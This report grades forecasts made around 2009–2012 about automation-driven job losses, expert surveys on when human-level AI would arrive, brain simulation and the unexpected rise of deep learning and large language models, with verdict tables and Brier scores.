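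The case against the predictions is that job losses are still small and total employment has kept growing. The United States had 170.0 million jobs in 2024, and *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects 5.2 million more by 2034. Retail is expected to lose the most jobs, but it was already under pressure from online shopping. The average doctor, whom Khosla expected computers to replace, is still in demand, partly because diagnosis is only one of a doctor's tasks and partly because a doctor is legally responsible for the patient.

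People have also been predicting mass unemployment from machines since at least the 1930s. If it does arrive, all of them will look early, including those who had no idea how it would happen. Ford deserves more credit because he explained why displaced workers might not be able to move into new jobs as they usually had, and which jobs would be most vulnerable. But the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions asked whether a reader who believed a prediction could have gained from it, and by that test all three did poorly for the 2010s. For example, a student who avoided medicine or a customer service job in 2012 for fear of software would have made a mistake.

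### Verdicts

Outcomes for the bureau's 2012 projections are from 2019 or earlier.

| Claim | Who made it | Forecaster group | Year made | Deadline | Forecast or goal | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers manage 85% of their relationship with a company without a human | Gartner | Firms | 2011 | 2020 | Forecast | No agreed measure | Unscorable |
| US employment grows 10.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2009 | 2018 | Forecast | 6.7% (1.5, predicted larger) | Partly correct |
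| US employment grows 14.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2012 | 2020 | Forecast | About 13.8% by 2019 (1.0) | Correct |
| Travel agents fall 1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2009 | 2018 | Forecast | Down 22% by 2016 (20, actual larger) | Too cautious |
| Travel agents grow 10% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2012 | 2020 | Forecast | Down 1% by 2016 | Wrong |
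| Medical transcriptionists grow 11% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2009 | 2018 | Forecast | Down more than 40% | Wrong |
| Medical transcriptionists grow 6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2012 | 2020 | Forecast | Number fell | Wrong |
| Cashiers grow 3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2009 | 2018 | Forecast | About 2%; job count within 2% | Correct |
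| Cashiers grow 7% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2012 | 2020 | Forecast | About 3.6 million in 2019, as projected | Correct |
| Translators and interpreters grow 22% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2009 | 2018 | Forecast | About 50% (2.2, actual larger) | Too cautious |
| Translators and interpreters grow 42% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2012 | 2020 | Forecast | About 33% by 2019 (1.3, predicted larger) | Partly correct |
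| Customer service representatives grow 18% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2009 | 2018 | Forecast | About 32% (1.8, actual larger) | Partly correct |
| Physicians and surgeons grow 22% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2009 | 2018 | Forecast | About 14% (1.5, predicted larger) | Partly correct |
| US employment grows 10.8% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2013 | 2022 | Forecast (comparison) | 13.2% (1.2, actual larger) | Correct |
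| US employment grows 6.5% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Government bodies | 2015 | 2024 | Forecast (comparison) | 12.9% (2.0, actual larger) | Partly correct |
| Machines can do most average workers' jobs | Martin Ford | Futurists | 2009 | None | Forecast (comparison) | No date to score against | Unscorable |
| Computers improve faster than many workers can adapt | Brynjolfsson and McAfee | Academic researchers | 2011 | None | Forecast (comparison) | No date to score against | Unscorable |
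| Software makes the average doctor unnecessary | Vinod Khosla | Firms | 2012 | "Eventually" | Forecast (comparison) | No date to score against | Unscorable |

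## What chance did AI researchers give human-level AI by 2020?

Ford's argument about jobs depended on machines that can do what an average worker does. Between 2009 and 2013 several researchers asked AI experts when such machines would exist. The typical answer was a 10% chance by the early or middle 2020s and a 50% chance by 2050 at the latest. Human-level AI did not arrive by 2020, but this is weak evidence about whether the experts were right, because their typical answer implied at most a 10% chance by then.

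### Four surveys

AGI-09 was a conference in Washington in March 2009 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the views of 21 participants. Eleven worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students, and most of the others did research for companies or independent organisations. The participants estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), do Nobel-quality science and exceed human ability.

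The median dates that participants gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine passing the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075, according to the *AGI-09 Survey* page by AI Impacts, a research group that collects such forecasts. Half of the participants therefore thought a machine had at least a 10% chance of passing by 2020. The group adds that when participants asked, the organisers told them to think of an hour-long test, because a chatbot might trick its way through a five-minute one.

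*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled attendees at a conference held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2011. It defined human-level machine intelligence as able to "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Thirty-five people responded, about 41% of those asked, and only 16 of them worked in AI, robotics, computer science or engineering. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence were 2028, 2050 and 2150. A quarter of the respondents gave it at least a 10% chance by 2020, while two thought it would never happen.

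Kruel interviewed 37 experts for LessWrong, and 20 gave all three dates. He set a lower bar by asking about AI roughly as good as people "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives the medians as 2025, 2035 and 2070.

Müller and Bostrom reported the largest poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups and got 170 answers. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They called this high-level machine intelligence, a new term, so that respondents would not associate the question with a particular camp. Across all four groups, the median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

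| Who answered | When | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 participants (Turing test) | 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference participants | 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviewees | 2011–12 | 20 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2012 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
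| Participants in two AGI conferences | 2012 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2013 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The most cited AI researchers | 2013 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

### Who answered and who didn't

People who attend AGI conferences don't represent AI researchers as a whole. Müller and Bostrom reported an unpublished poll from a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth, where AI researchers marked the field's fiftieth anniversary. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Less than three years later, most AGI-09 participants expected human-level AI within a few decades. The 2006 question was about a more demanding goal, since it required every aspect of intelligence, but much of the difference must come from who was asked.

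AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) argues that people who work on AGI are likely to be too optimistic, because optimists are more likely to take up such work and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers have probably thought about the question more than anyone else. About ten of Kruel's interviewees were AGI researchers, and his median dates are among the earliest.

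Refusals could bias the results in the same direction. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". They therefore picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by email to answer. Only three did. All three expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their group's average, but three answers are too few to draw a conclusion from.

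The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, considers the most cited researchers the only group in these surveys that consists mainly of AI scientists, isn't dominated by AGI enthusiasts and was chosen by an objective rule. But 71 of the 100 did not answer. The 29 who did put a 50% chance of human-level AI ten years later than the AGI conference participants did, but a 10% chance only two years later. So selection bias probably distorted the later dates more than the estimated chance of human-level AI by the early 2020s.

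Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, thought the agreement between the surveys was mostly evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions, rather than evidence that the surveys were right. The surveys also shared some respondents, so they are not independent.

### What a missed 10% chance shows

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen. Suppose one person in 2010 gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2020, another gave it 1%, and a reader thought each was equally likely to have the odds right. The first person gave a 90% chance to what happened, and the second gave it 99%. After 2020, the reader should therefore lower the chance that the first person had the odds right from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

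Surveying more people doesn't make a 10% forecast easier to check, because all of their forecasts concern the same event. Checking such forecasts takes many separate events, about a tenth of which should happen if the forecasts are good. If a single event doesn't happen, a 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, but as with LessWrong's forecasts, that is weak evidence of skill.

Some questions in the same surveys do have clear answers. Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents also estimated the chance that Watson would win at *Jeopardy!* a month later. Watson won, so their median estimate of 64.5% gets a Brier score of 0.13. A 50% guess would have scored 0.25, but the improvement is modest given that IBM had already published Watson's test results. Philosophers were the most doubtful, with a median of 50%.

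Forecasts of many small milestones are more informative. A 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers when there would be a 50% chance of specific achievements, such as AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series. By the count in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the researchers expected six of them too early and six too late, which is the even split that good 50% forecasts should produce. The survey came several years after the others, when progress was easier to see, so it doesn't show that experts in 2010 were equally good.

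### Shane Legg

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, was much more definite than the surveys. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a post from the end of 2009, he named 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI (Legg, 2009). His average was 2028, because he gave some weight to the 2030s, and he was 90% sure that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He expected supercomputers to reach about an exaflop by 2020, so he thought the main difficulty would be finding the right algorithms. He also thought brain research was already narrowing that search.

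Carl Shulman commented on the post that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both brain research and AI. He said the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him, but conceded that they were probably a biased sample.

In 2011 Legg gave Kruel dates of 2018, 2028 and 2050 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. His earlier post had implied at least a 90% chance by 2036, so he had become less sure that it would come soon, as Shulman's objection implied he should.

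At the end of that year he made a forecast that is easier to grade. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple problems, including new ones. In 2019 separate programs had each of these abilities, but no single system combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could chat, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't hear. Google has since built robot controllers on its Gemini models, which also handle sound. Legg's forecast was a few years too early.

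Shane Legg has barely changed his date for human-level AI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he sees a 50% chance that by 2028 an agent will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full" AGI, which could also invent scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after that. He has also suggested a test in which the system must pass all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point.

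### The sceptics

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised its views in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel doubted there would be a large-scale loss of control or an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. It wanted researchers to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. It also noted that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

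The panel gave no dates or probabilities, so we can't score the accuracy of its scepticism. It was right that the dangers of the next few years were more mundane, such as criminals using learning software to study their victims. But it had based its expectations on slow past progress, which proved a poor guide within a few years. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman reported that many AI researchers had changed their minds. Progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

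The economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, made a similar assumption explicit. In 2012 he returned to a conference in his old field, probabilistic reasoning, and guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the remaining 90–95% would take between 180 and 380 years, and Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

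Hanson kept asking specialists about their own fields. In 2013 Claire Cardie, who worked on language, said her field had come 20% of the way. In 2014 Aaron Dollar said robotic grasping had come less than 1%, although progress was speeding up. These two answers fit later events well, because AI's handling of language improved greatly in the next decade while robots still struggle to pick things up. Other answers look much too low. In 2013 Wendy Hall thought computer-assisted training had moved less than 1% of the way in twenty years, but within about a decade students were using chatbots as tutors.

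Hanson's method has the advantage that researchers know more about their field's past than its future, but the calculation only works if progress continues at the same speed. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* found that 44% of Hanson's respondents who answered the question reported acceleration, compared with 67% in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The calculation gives about 372 years from Hanson's answers and about 36 from the 2016 ones, so the result depends heavily on who answers and when.

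### A simulated human brain

Another route to human-level AI was to copy the brain. In July 2009 Henry Markram, who directed the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he would simulate a human brain in a computer, and that "we can do it within 10 years". He also promised that a hologram would speak to the conference. BBC's *Artificial brain '10 years away'* described the goal as a detailed, functional artificial brain and noted that he had already built elements of a rat brain.

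The European Union backed Markram's plan, and the Human Brain Project began in 2013. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project was supposed to cost €1 billion but received €607 million, and describes trouble in its first year under Markram. By then one of its main aims was to build tools for studying the brain, a much more modest goal than a talking hologram.

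On the tenth anniversary of the talk, Yong (2019) concluded in *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* that Markram had failed. Markram told Yong that he had never meant the simulation to do much, and that it was a test bed where scientists could test hypotheses without experimenting on animals. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay thought this reasoning was circular, because scientists would need to understand the brain very well before they could build a simulation worth testing ideas on.

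The forecast is still far from true. *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article by the investment firm Nexithon Technologies, describes a March 2026 demonstration in which the company Eon Systems ran a copy of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons in a simulated body. The simulated fly walked and groomed itself but could not form memories. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. In November 2026, Stanford researchers were only planning to collect the data for a model of the human brain over the next five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) says that questions remain about whether the project is feasible.

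### Had human-level AI arrived by December 2026?

The answer depends on how each survey defined human-level AI, and the Turing test is the clearest example. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 students and online workers. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36% of the time without these instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

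ELIZA's result suggests that Turing's 30% threshold was low. In 2014, in five-minute conversations, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy persuaded 10 of 30 judges that it was human, just over that threshold. This shouldn't count as a pass, because this sort of trick is why the organisers recommended an hour-long test. If it did count, the AGI-09 respondents' 10% chance by 2020 would have a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

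GPT-4.5's result is much stronger, but it also doesn't show whether the model would pass the hour-long test. Judges made small talk in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. Experienced judges with an hour would probably identify the machine more often.

One AGI-09 respondent predicted another difficulty. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes the respondent's view that Nobel-quality science would be easier for AI than the Turing test, because to pass the test a machine must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Later Turing tests support the point about hiding superiority. Jones and Bergen's judges were especially accurate when they chose the witness who didn't know something that any AI would know, and GPT-4.5 did far better when given a limited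 human character to play.

AI's best results in 2026 were in mathematics. An OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the specialist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. In November AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results make it hard to maintain that machines lack the scientific creativity that Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires.

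The same systems still fail at much easier things. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Some leading models also guess when they don't know a fact. In a November 2026 test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer every question correctly, and on 59% of those it missed, it gave a wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know. Robots still can't do most manual work.

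| What the machine must do | Who used the definition | Their 50% date | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the Turing test | AGI-09 participants | 2040 | Yes for five minutes, not settled for an hour |
| Match people, perhaps unevenly, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | Kruel's interviewees | 2035 | Arguably |
| Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | Oxford conference participants | 2050 | No |
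| Do most professions as well as a typical human | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2040 | No |
| Do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, with no weak point that testers can find | Shane Legg | 2028 | No |

Whether AI meets Kruel's definition is the most debatable. AI is far ahead of typical people in mathematics and programming, and the phrase "perhaps unevenly" allows for gaps in its abilities, but it still can't do the whole job of a professional engineer or laboratory scientist. Müller and Bostrom's definition is further from being met because many professions, such as nursing and plumbing, involve physical work. They later acknowledged that they should perhaps have said whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people have.

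So far the surveys' dates look reasonable or somewhat late. By December 2026, human-level AI had not arrived by the stricter definitions, but none of the 50% dates had passed either. By the looser definitions, it arrived roughly ten to fifteen years before those dates. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey also asked for a milestone after which human-level AI would follow within five years. One respondent named the Turing test, and another named AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. If the results of 2025 and 2026 count as meeting these milestones, the deadlines for human-level AI are 2030 and 2031.

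### Verdicts

Forecasts with a probability get a Brier score instead of a verdict. The table leaves out forecasts whose dates have not yet arrived.

| Claim | Who made it | Forecaster group | Year made | Deadline | Forecast or goal | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the Turing test (10% chance) | AGI-09 participants | Academic researchers | 2009 | 2020 | Forecast | No machine passed an hour-long test | Brier score 0.01 |
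| Human-level AI (10% chance) | Shane Legg | Academic researchers | 2011 | 2018 | Forecast | Did not arrive | Brier score 0.01 |
| One system learns basic vision, hearing, movement and language | Shane Legg | Academic researchers | 2011 | 2019 | Forecast | Separate systems in 2019; Gato came close in 2022, and later models added hearing | Late |
| Fastest supercomputer reaches about an exaflop | Shane Legg | Academic researchers | 2009 | 2020 | Forecast | 0.44 exaflops (2.3, predicted larger); 1.1 in 2022 | Late |
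| A computer simulates a human brain | Henry Markram | Academic researchers | 2009 | 2019 | Forecast | Fruit fly brain, without memory, in 2026 | Wrong |
| Watson wins at *Jeopardy!* (64.5% chance) | Oxford conference participants | Academic researchers | 2011 | 2011 | Forecast (comparison) | Watson won | Brier score 0.13 |
| AI can do most human professions (10% chance) | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Academic researchers | 2012–13 | 2022 | Forecast (comparison) | It could not | Brier score 0.01 |
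| AI matches people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming (10% chance) | Kruel's interviewees | Academic researchers | 2011–12 | 2025 | Forecast (comparison) | Depends on which people and how evenly | Unscorable |
| An intelligence explosion is unlikely | AAAI panel | Academic researchers | 2009 | None | Forecast (comparison) | No date to score against | Unscorable |

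## Why did so few forecasts foresee deep learning and large language models?

The large language models that came closest to human-level AI by 2026 are neural networks. Between 2008 and 2012, many people forecast when human-level AI would arrive, but those who said how it would be built usually named a method other than neural networks.

### What forecasters expected to work

Some forecasters put their hopes in the semantic web, and Henry Markram wanted to simulate the brain. Other researchers were building cognitive architectures, programs with separate parts for functions such as memory, attention and planning, based on psychologists' theories of the mind. Many favoured Bayesian methods, in which a program stores probabilities and uses a standard formula to update them as evidence comes in. For example, it might raise the probability that a patient has a disease after a positive test.

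The organisers of the AGI-09 survey asked which approach would produce the first human-level AI. According to AI Impacts, the options were formal neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems, and a combination of several of these. Goertzel and colleagues report that respondents strongly agreed a combination was best. Probability theory did best among the single approaches, but none had strong support from more than a few people.

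The same survey asked what difference $100 billion a year in research funding would make (misprinted as $1 billion in some copies). Participants moved their predicted dates by only a few years. Several thought the money would slow progress by drawing scholars into money-making and administration, and many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers sincere, since the respondents would have gained most from the funding. The respondents were still largely wrong, because large language models needed a great deal of money and not much new theory.

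Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013. Respondents could tick any of 17 options they thought might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. The table shows ten of the options.

| Rank | Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cognitive science | 48% |
| Joint 2 | Cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Joint 2 | Methods copied from the brain's own workings | 42% |
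| 4 | Neural networks | 40% |
| 5 | Faster computers | 37% |
| 6 | Large collections of data | 36% |
| 8 | Something nobody has thought of yet | 33% |
| Joint 9 | Simulating a whole brain | 29% |
| 12 | Systems based on logic | 21% |
| 17 | Bayesian networks | 3% |

Neural networks, hardware and data, the three main ingredients of later systems, ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. These ranks are weaker evidence of foresight than they appear, because respondents could tick several options. The shares add up to about 470%, so the average respondent ticked 4.7 options, and someone ticking that many at random would have had a 28% chance of including neural networks. At most 36% can have ticked all three, and respondents did not have to say that the three belonged together.

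Outside the surveys, few forecasters mentioned AI methods. In LessWrong's *New Year's Predictions Thread*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted "videoconferencing" for the 2010s. He was right, but it was an odd choice for someone who worked on AI full time.

### From a picture contest to agents

ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which each program learned from 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses at the category of each new picture. In 2011 the best program got all five guesses wrong on 25.8% of pictures. In October 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto did so on only 15.3%. The runner-up that year used features that people had designed, and failed on 26.2%.

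Their design was an old one. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so a detector that has learned to spot an edge can find one anywhere. Banks had used such networks to read cheques, but the networks did not scale up to harder images, according to Bryn Mawr College's lecture slides *Object Recognition* (2025). Yann LeCun and a few others kept working on them, believing that larger versions would succeed with enough data. The Toronto network had 60 million weights and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, agrees in *Deep Learning* (2018) that more computing power and data helped make the old idea practical for the first time.

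Language took longer. In the mid-2010s most language networks read a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow and often lost track of earlier words. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer to improve translation. A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers, then does three things with every word:

1. It calculates a score for how relevant each of the other words is.
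2. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. It blends the other words' numbers in those proportions and adds the result to the word's own numbers.

A trained transformer processing "it" in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big" gives "trophy" a large share of its attention. If the last word is "small", "suitcase" gets the larger share. Stacking dozens of attention layers lets the network combine information in complicated ways. The network can also process all the words at once, which suits graphics cards well.

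OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next word in large amounts of text. This needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the right answer. GPT-3, published in May 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion words and word fragments. If its prompt contained two or three examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, it could often complete the next example correctly, although nobody had trained it for that task.

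For ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a large language model further on people's ratings of its answers. From 2024, companies also trained models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and rewarded the chains of reasoning that led to correct ones. An agent is a model like this running in a loop. It writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. By 2026 agents were finishing research tasks that take a person several hours.

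### Why more data and computing kept helping

Older language programs tended to stop improving much after a certain point because their designers had limited what they could learn. If a program predicts each word by counting which words usually follow the previous two, more text helps it little once its counts are good, because it can't use any earlier words. A large transformer can use thousands of earlier words, and a larger one can store rarer patterns.

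In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained many transformers of different sizes and tracked their "loss", which measures how badly a network predicts the next word. Loss fell smoothly as they increased the computing, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing used for training. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Improving networks this way was expensive but predictable, so a company could estimate how well a much bigger network would perform before paying for it.

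An 11% cut in loss can reflect a large gain in ability, because models learn the easy predictions first. Almost any model can guess the word after "once upon a", but a network must have learned some multiplication to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" in text it has never seen. As the loss falls, more of the remaining improvement has to come from learning facts, grammar and ways of reasoning. Researchers can measure the loss curves, but nobody has a complete theory of why they are so smooth.

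### What a careful reader could have known by 2012

Some evidence of how much more data could help was already public. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested several programs that chose between easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too". All of them were still improving when the training text reached a billion words. In a 2009 article, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Their example was a program that fills holes in photographs by borrowing from similar pictures, which did badly until its collection grew from thousands of pictures to millions. They recommended learning from unlabelled data, as GPT-3 later did, because there was so much more of it.

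In the same year Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford showed that a graphics card could train a certain kind of deep network up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. Training a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. In 2011 Microsoft made a large gain in recognising speech in recorded phone calls.

A reader who put these results together could reasonably have forecast a big improvement in speech and image recognition. Forecasting a machine that writes programs would have taken a further argument. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who specialises in data compression, had made one online in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in July 2009. He had published an earlier version in 1999 as *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*.

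Mahoney began with a result from information theory. If a program gives a piece of text the probability P, the shortest code for that text takes about log₂(1/P) bits. A sentence with a probability of one in eight needs 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million sentence needs about 20. To compress text well, a program therefore has to predict what people write by giving it high probabilities. For example, it should give "recognize speech" a higher probability than "reckon eyes peach", although the two sound alike.

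He then connected prediction to the Turing test. A program that can calculate the probability of any string of text can also calculate the probability of an answer to a given question, by dividing the probability of the question and answer together by that of the question alone. If its probabilities match those of human writers, it can choose answers in the same proportions as people do, and a judge can't tell it from a person. Today's chatbots work in a similar way, generating an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next word. The loss that OpenAI measured in 2020 also measures compression, because it gives the number of bits per word the network would need to encode text.

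The argument is sound, but it applies to a perfect predictor. It doesn't show how to build a good one, or how good an imperfect one must be. Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn a language from unlabelled text alone, and he did not know whether his benchmark would lead to AI.

He also made an important mistake in expecting more text to produce worse models. He feared that a program could count how often a sentence appeared without learning any rules. Mainly for this reason, and partly because computers had little memory, he used only one gigabyte of Wikipedia in his benchmark, about as much language as he thought a person processes in a lifetime. GPT-3 learned from more than a thousand times as much text, and the additional text made it better.

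The related Hutter Prize, which pays people for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, made the same mistake harder to notice. Its rules add the size of the program to the size of the compressed text. Gwern calculates in *Hutter Prize* that a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte has to compress about 800 terabytes to offset its extra size. The contest therefore excluded the kind of model that eventually proved Mahoney right. A transformer did reach the top of Mahoney's own benchmark, which had looser limits.

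### A president's foot on the scale

On October 22, 2012, less than two weeks after the Toronto network's win, Andrej Karpathy published a post about computer vision subtitled "we are really, really far away". He was a doctoral student at Stanford and later helped found OpenAI. His example was a photograph of a White House aide weighing himself in a locker room while President Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale (reprinted in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, Eversberg, 2024).

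Karpathy listed what a viewer needs to know to find this photo funny. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. A scale measures force, so Obama's foot will raise the reading. The aide can't see Obama, people are sensitive about their weight, and the onlookers are laughing at the confusion they expect the aide to feel. People understand all this in about half a second, while the best programs of the time could put a single label on an image or draw a box around an object.

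Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, also considered whether "lots more data" and some clever learning would be enough. He doubted it because he couldn't see where a computer would find data about how a scale works. He thought a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

Karpathy described the problem very well, and he was right that the data mattered most. But people had already written down how scales work, how mirrors work and why weight embarrasses people, and a model could learn much of this by training on enough text and images. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 explained the joke in this photograph. Karpathy worried that his own post might have been in its training data, which is a fair objection to that test, but today's models easily explain similar new photographs.

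Karpathy had already been too cautious in April 2011, when he sorted small images from a standard test set by hand and guessed that programs would struggle to get above 80% accuracy and might eventually reach 85% to 90%. By 2015 the best had reached 95%, and he added a note that his prediction had been "way off". He was well informed and had no obvious reason to be pessimistic. He judged what was possible by asking how a person could program each step, but learning from data made most of that programming unnecessary.

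### How long would Go take?

The board game Go was the standard example of something computers could not do. Each turn offers about 200 choices, compared with fewer than 40 in chess. It is also hard to tell who is winning, because a piece's value depends on whether the opponent can capture it many moves later. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* repeats a 1997 New York Times prediction that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go.

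Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who had designed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, was much more optimistic. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that somebody could build a world-champion Go machine within ten years by brute force. He expected a new chip to be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, a machine with hundreds of such chips to gain another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law to add a third factor of 100. The machine would then be a million times as fast as Deep Blue, enough to spend up to a million steps on each position working out which stones were safe.

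DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. Hsu correctly predicted the date but not the method. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, because one neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning from a position.

Go programmers had not expected the method, and most had not expected the date. Since about 2006 the best programs had used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays thousands of partly random games from a position and favours moves that lead to more wins. In July 2014 Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in *Go-bot, Go* that Monte Carlo tree search with "a dash of knowledge" would eventually match the best players. They did not mention neural networks. Programmers began to consider them only late that year, according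 to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

A 2012 machine learning textbook came closer. In a passage den Hengst quotes, it said that random search worked better in Go because learning to judge positions was very difficult. It added that methods that could learn to judge positions accurately and still run fast would be very interesting. AlphaGo's second network later learned to do this.

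At a June 2012 celebration of Turing's centenary, a moderator asked the audience, which included many winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, when computers would beat the best Go players. Ken Thompson, who co-invented the Unix operating system, had just recalled a 1980 meeting at which everyone but him was far too optimistic about chess. Only one person raised a hand for less than ten years, and people laughed. Some in the audience seem to have understood "ten years" as "about ten years" and others as "within ten years", so the tally excludes this show of hands.

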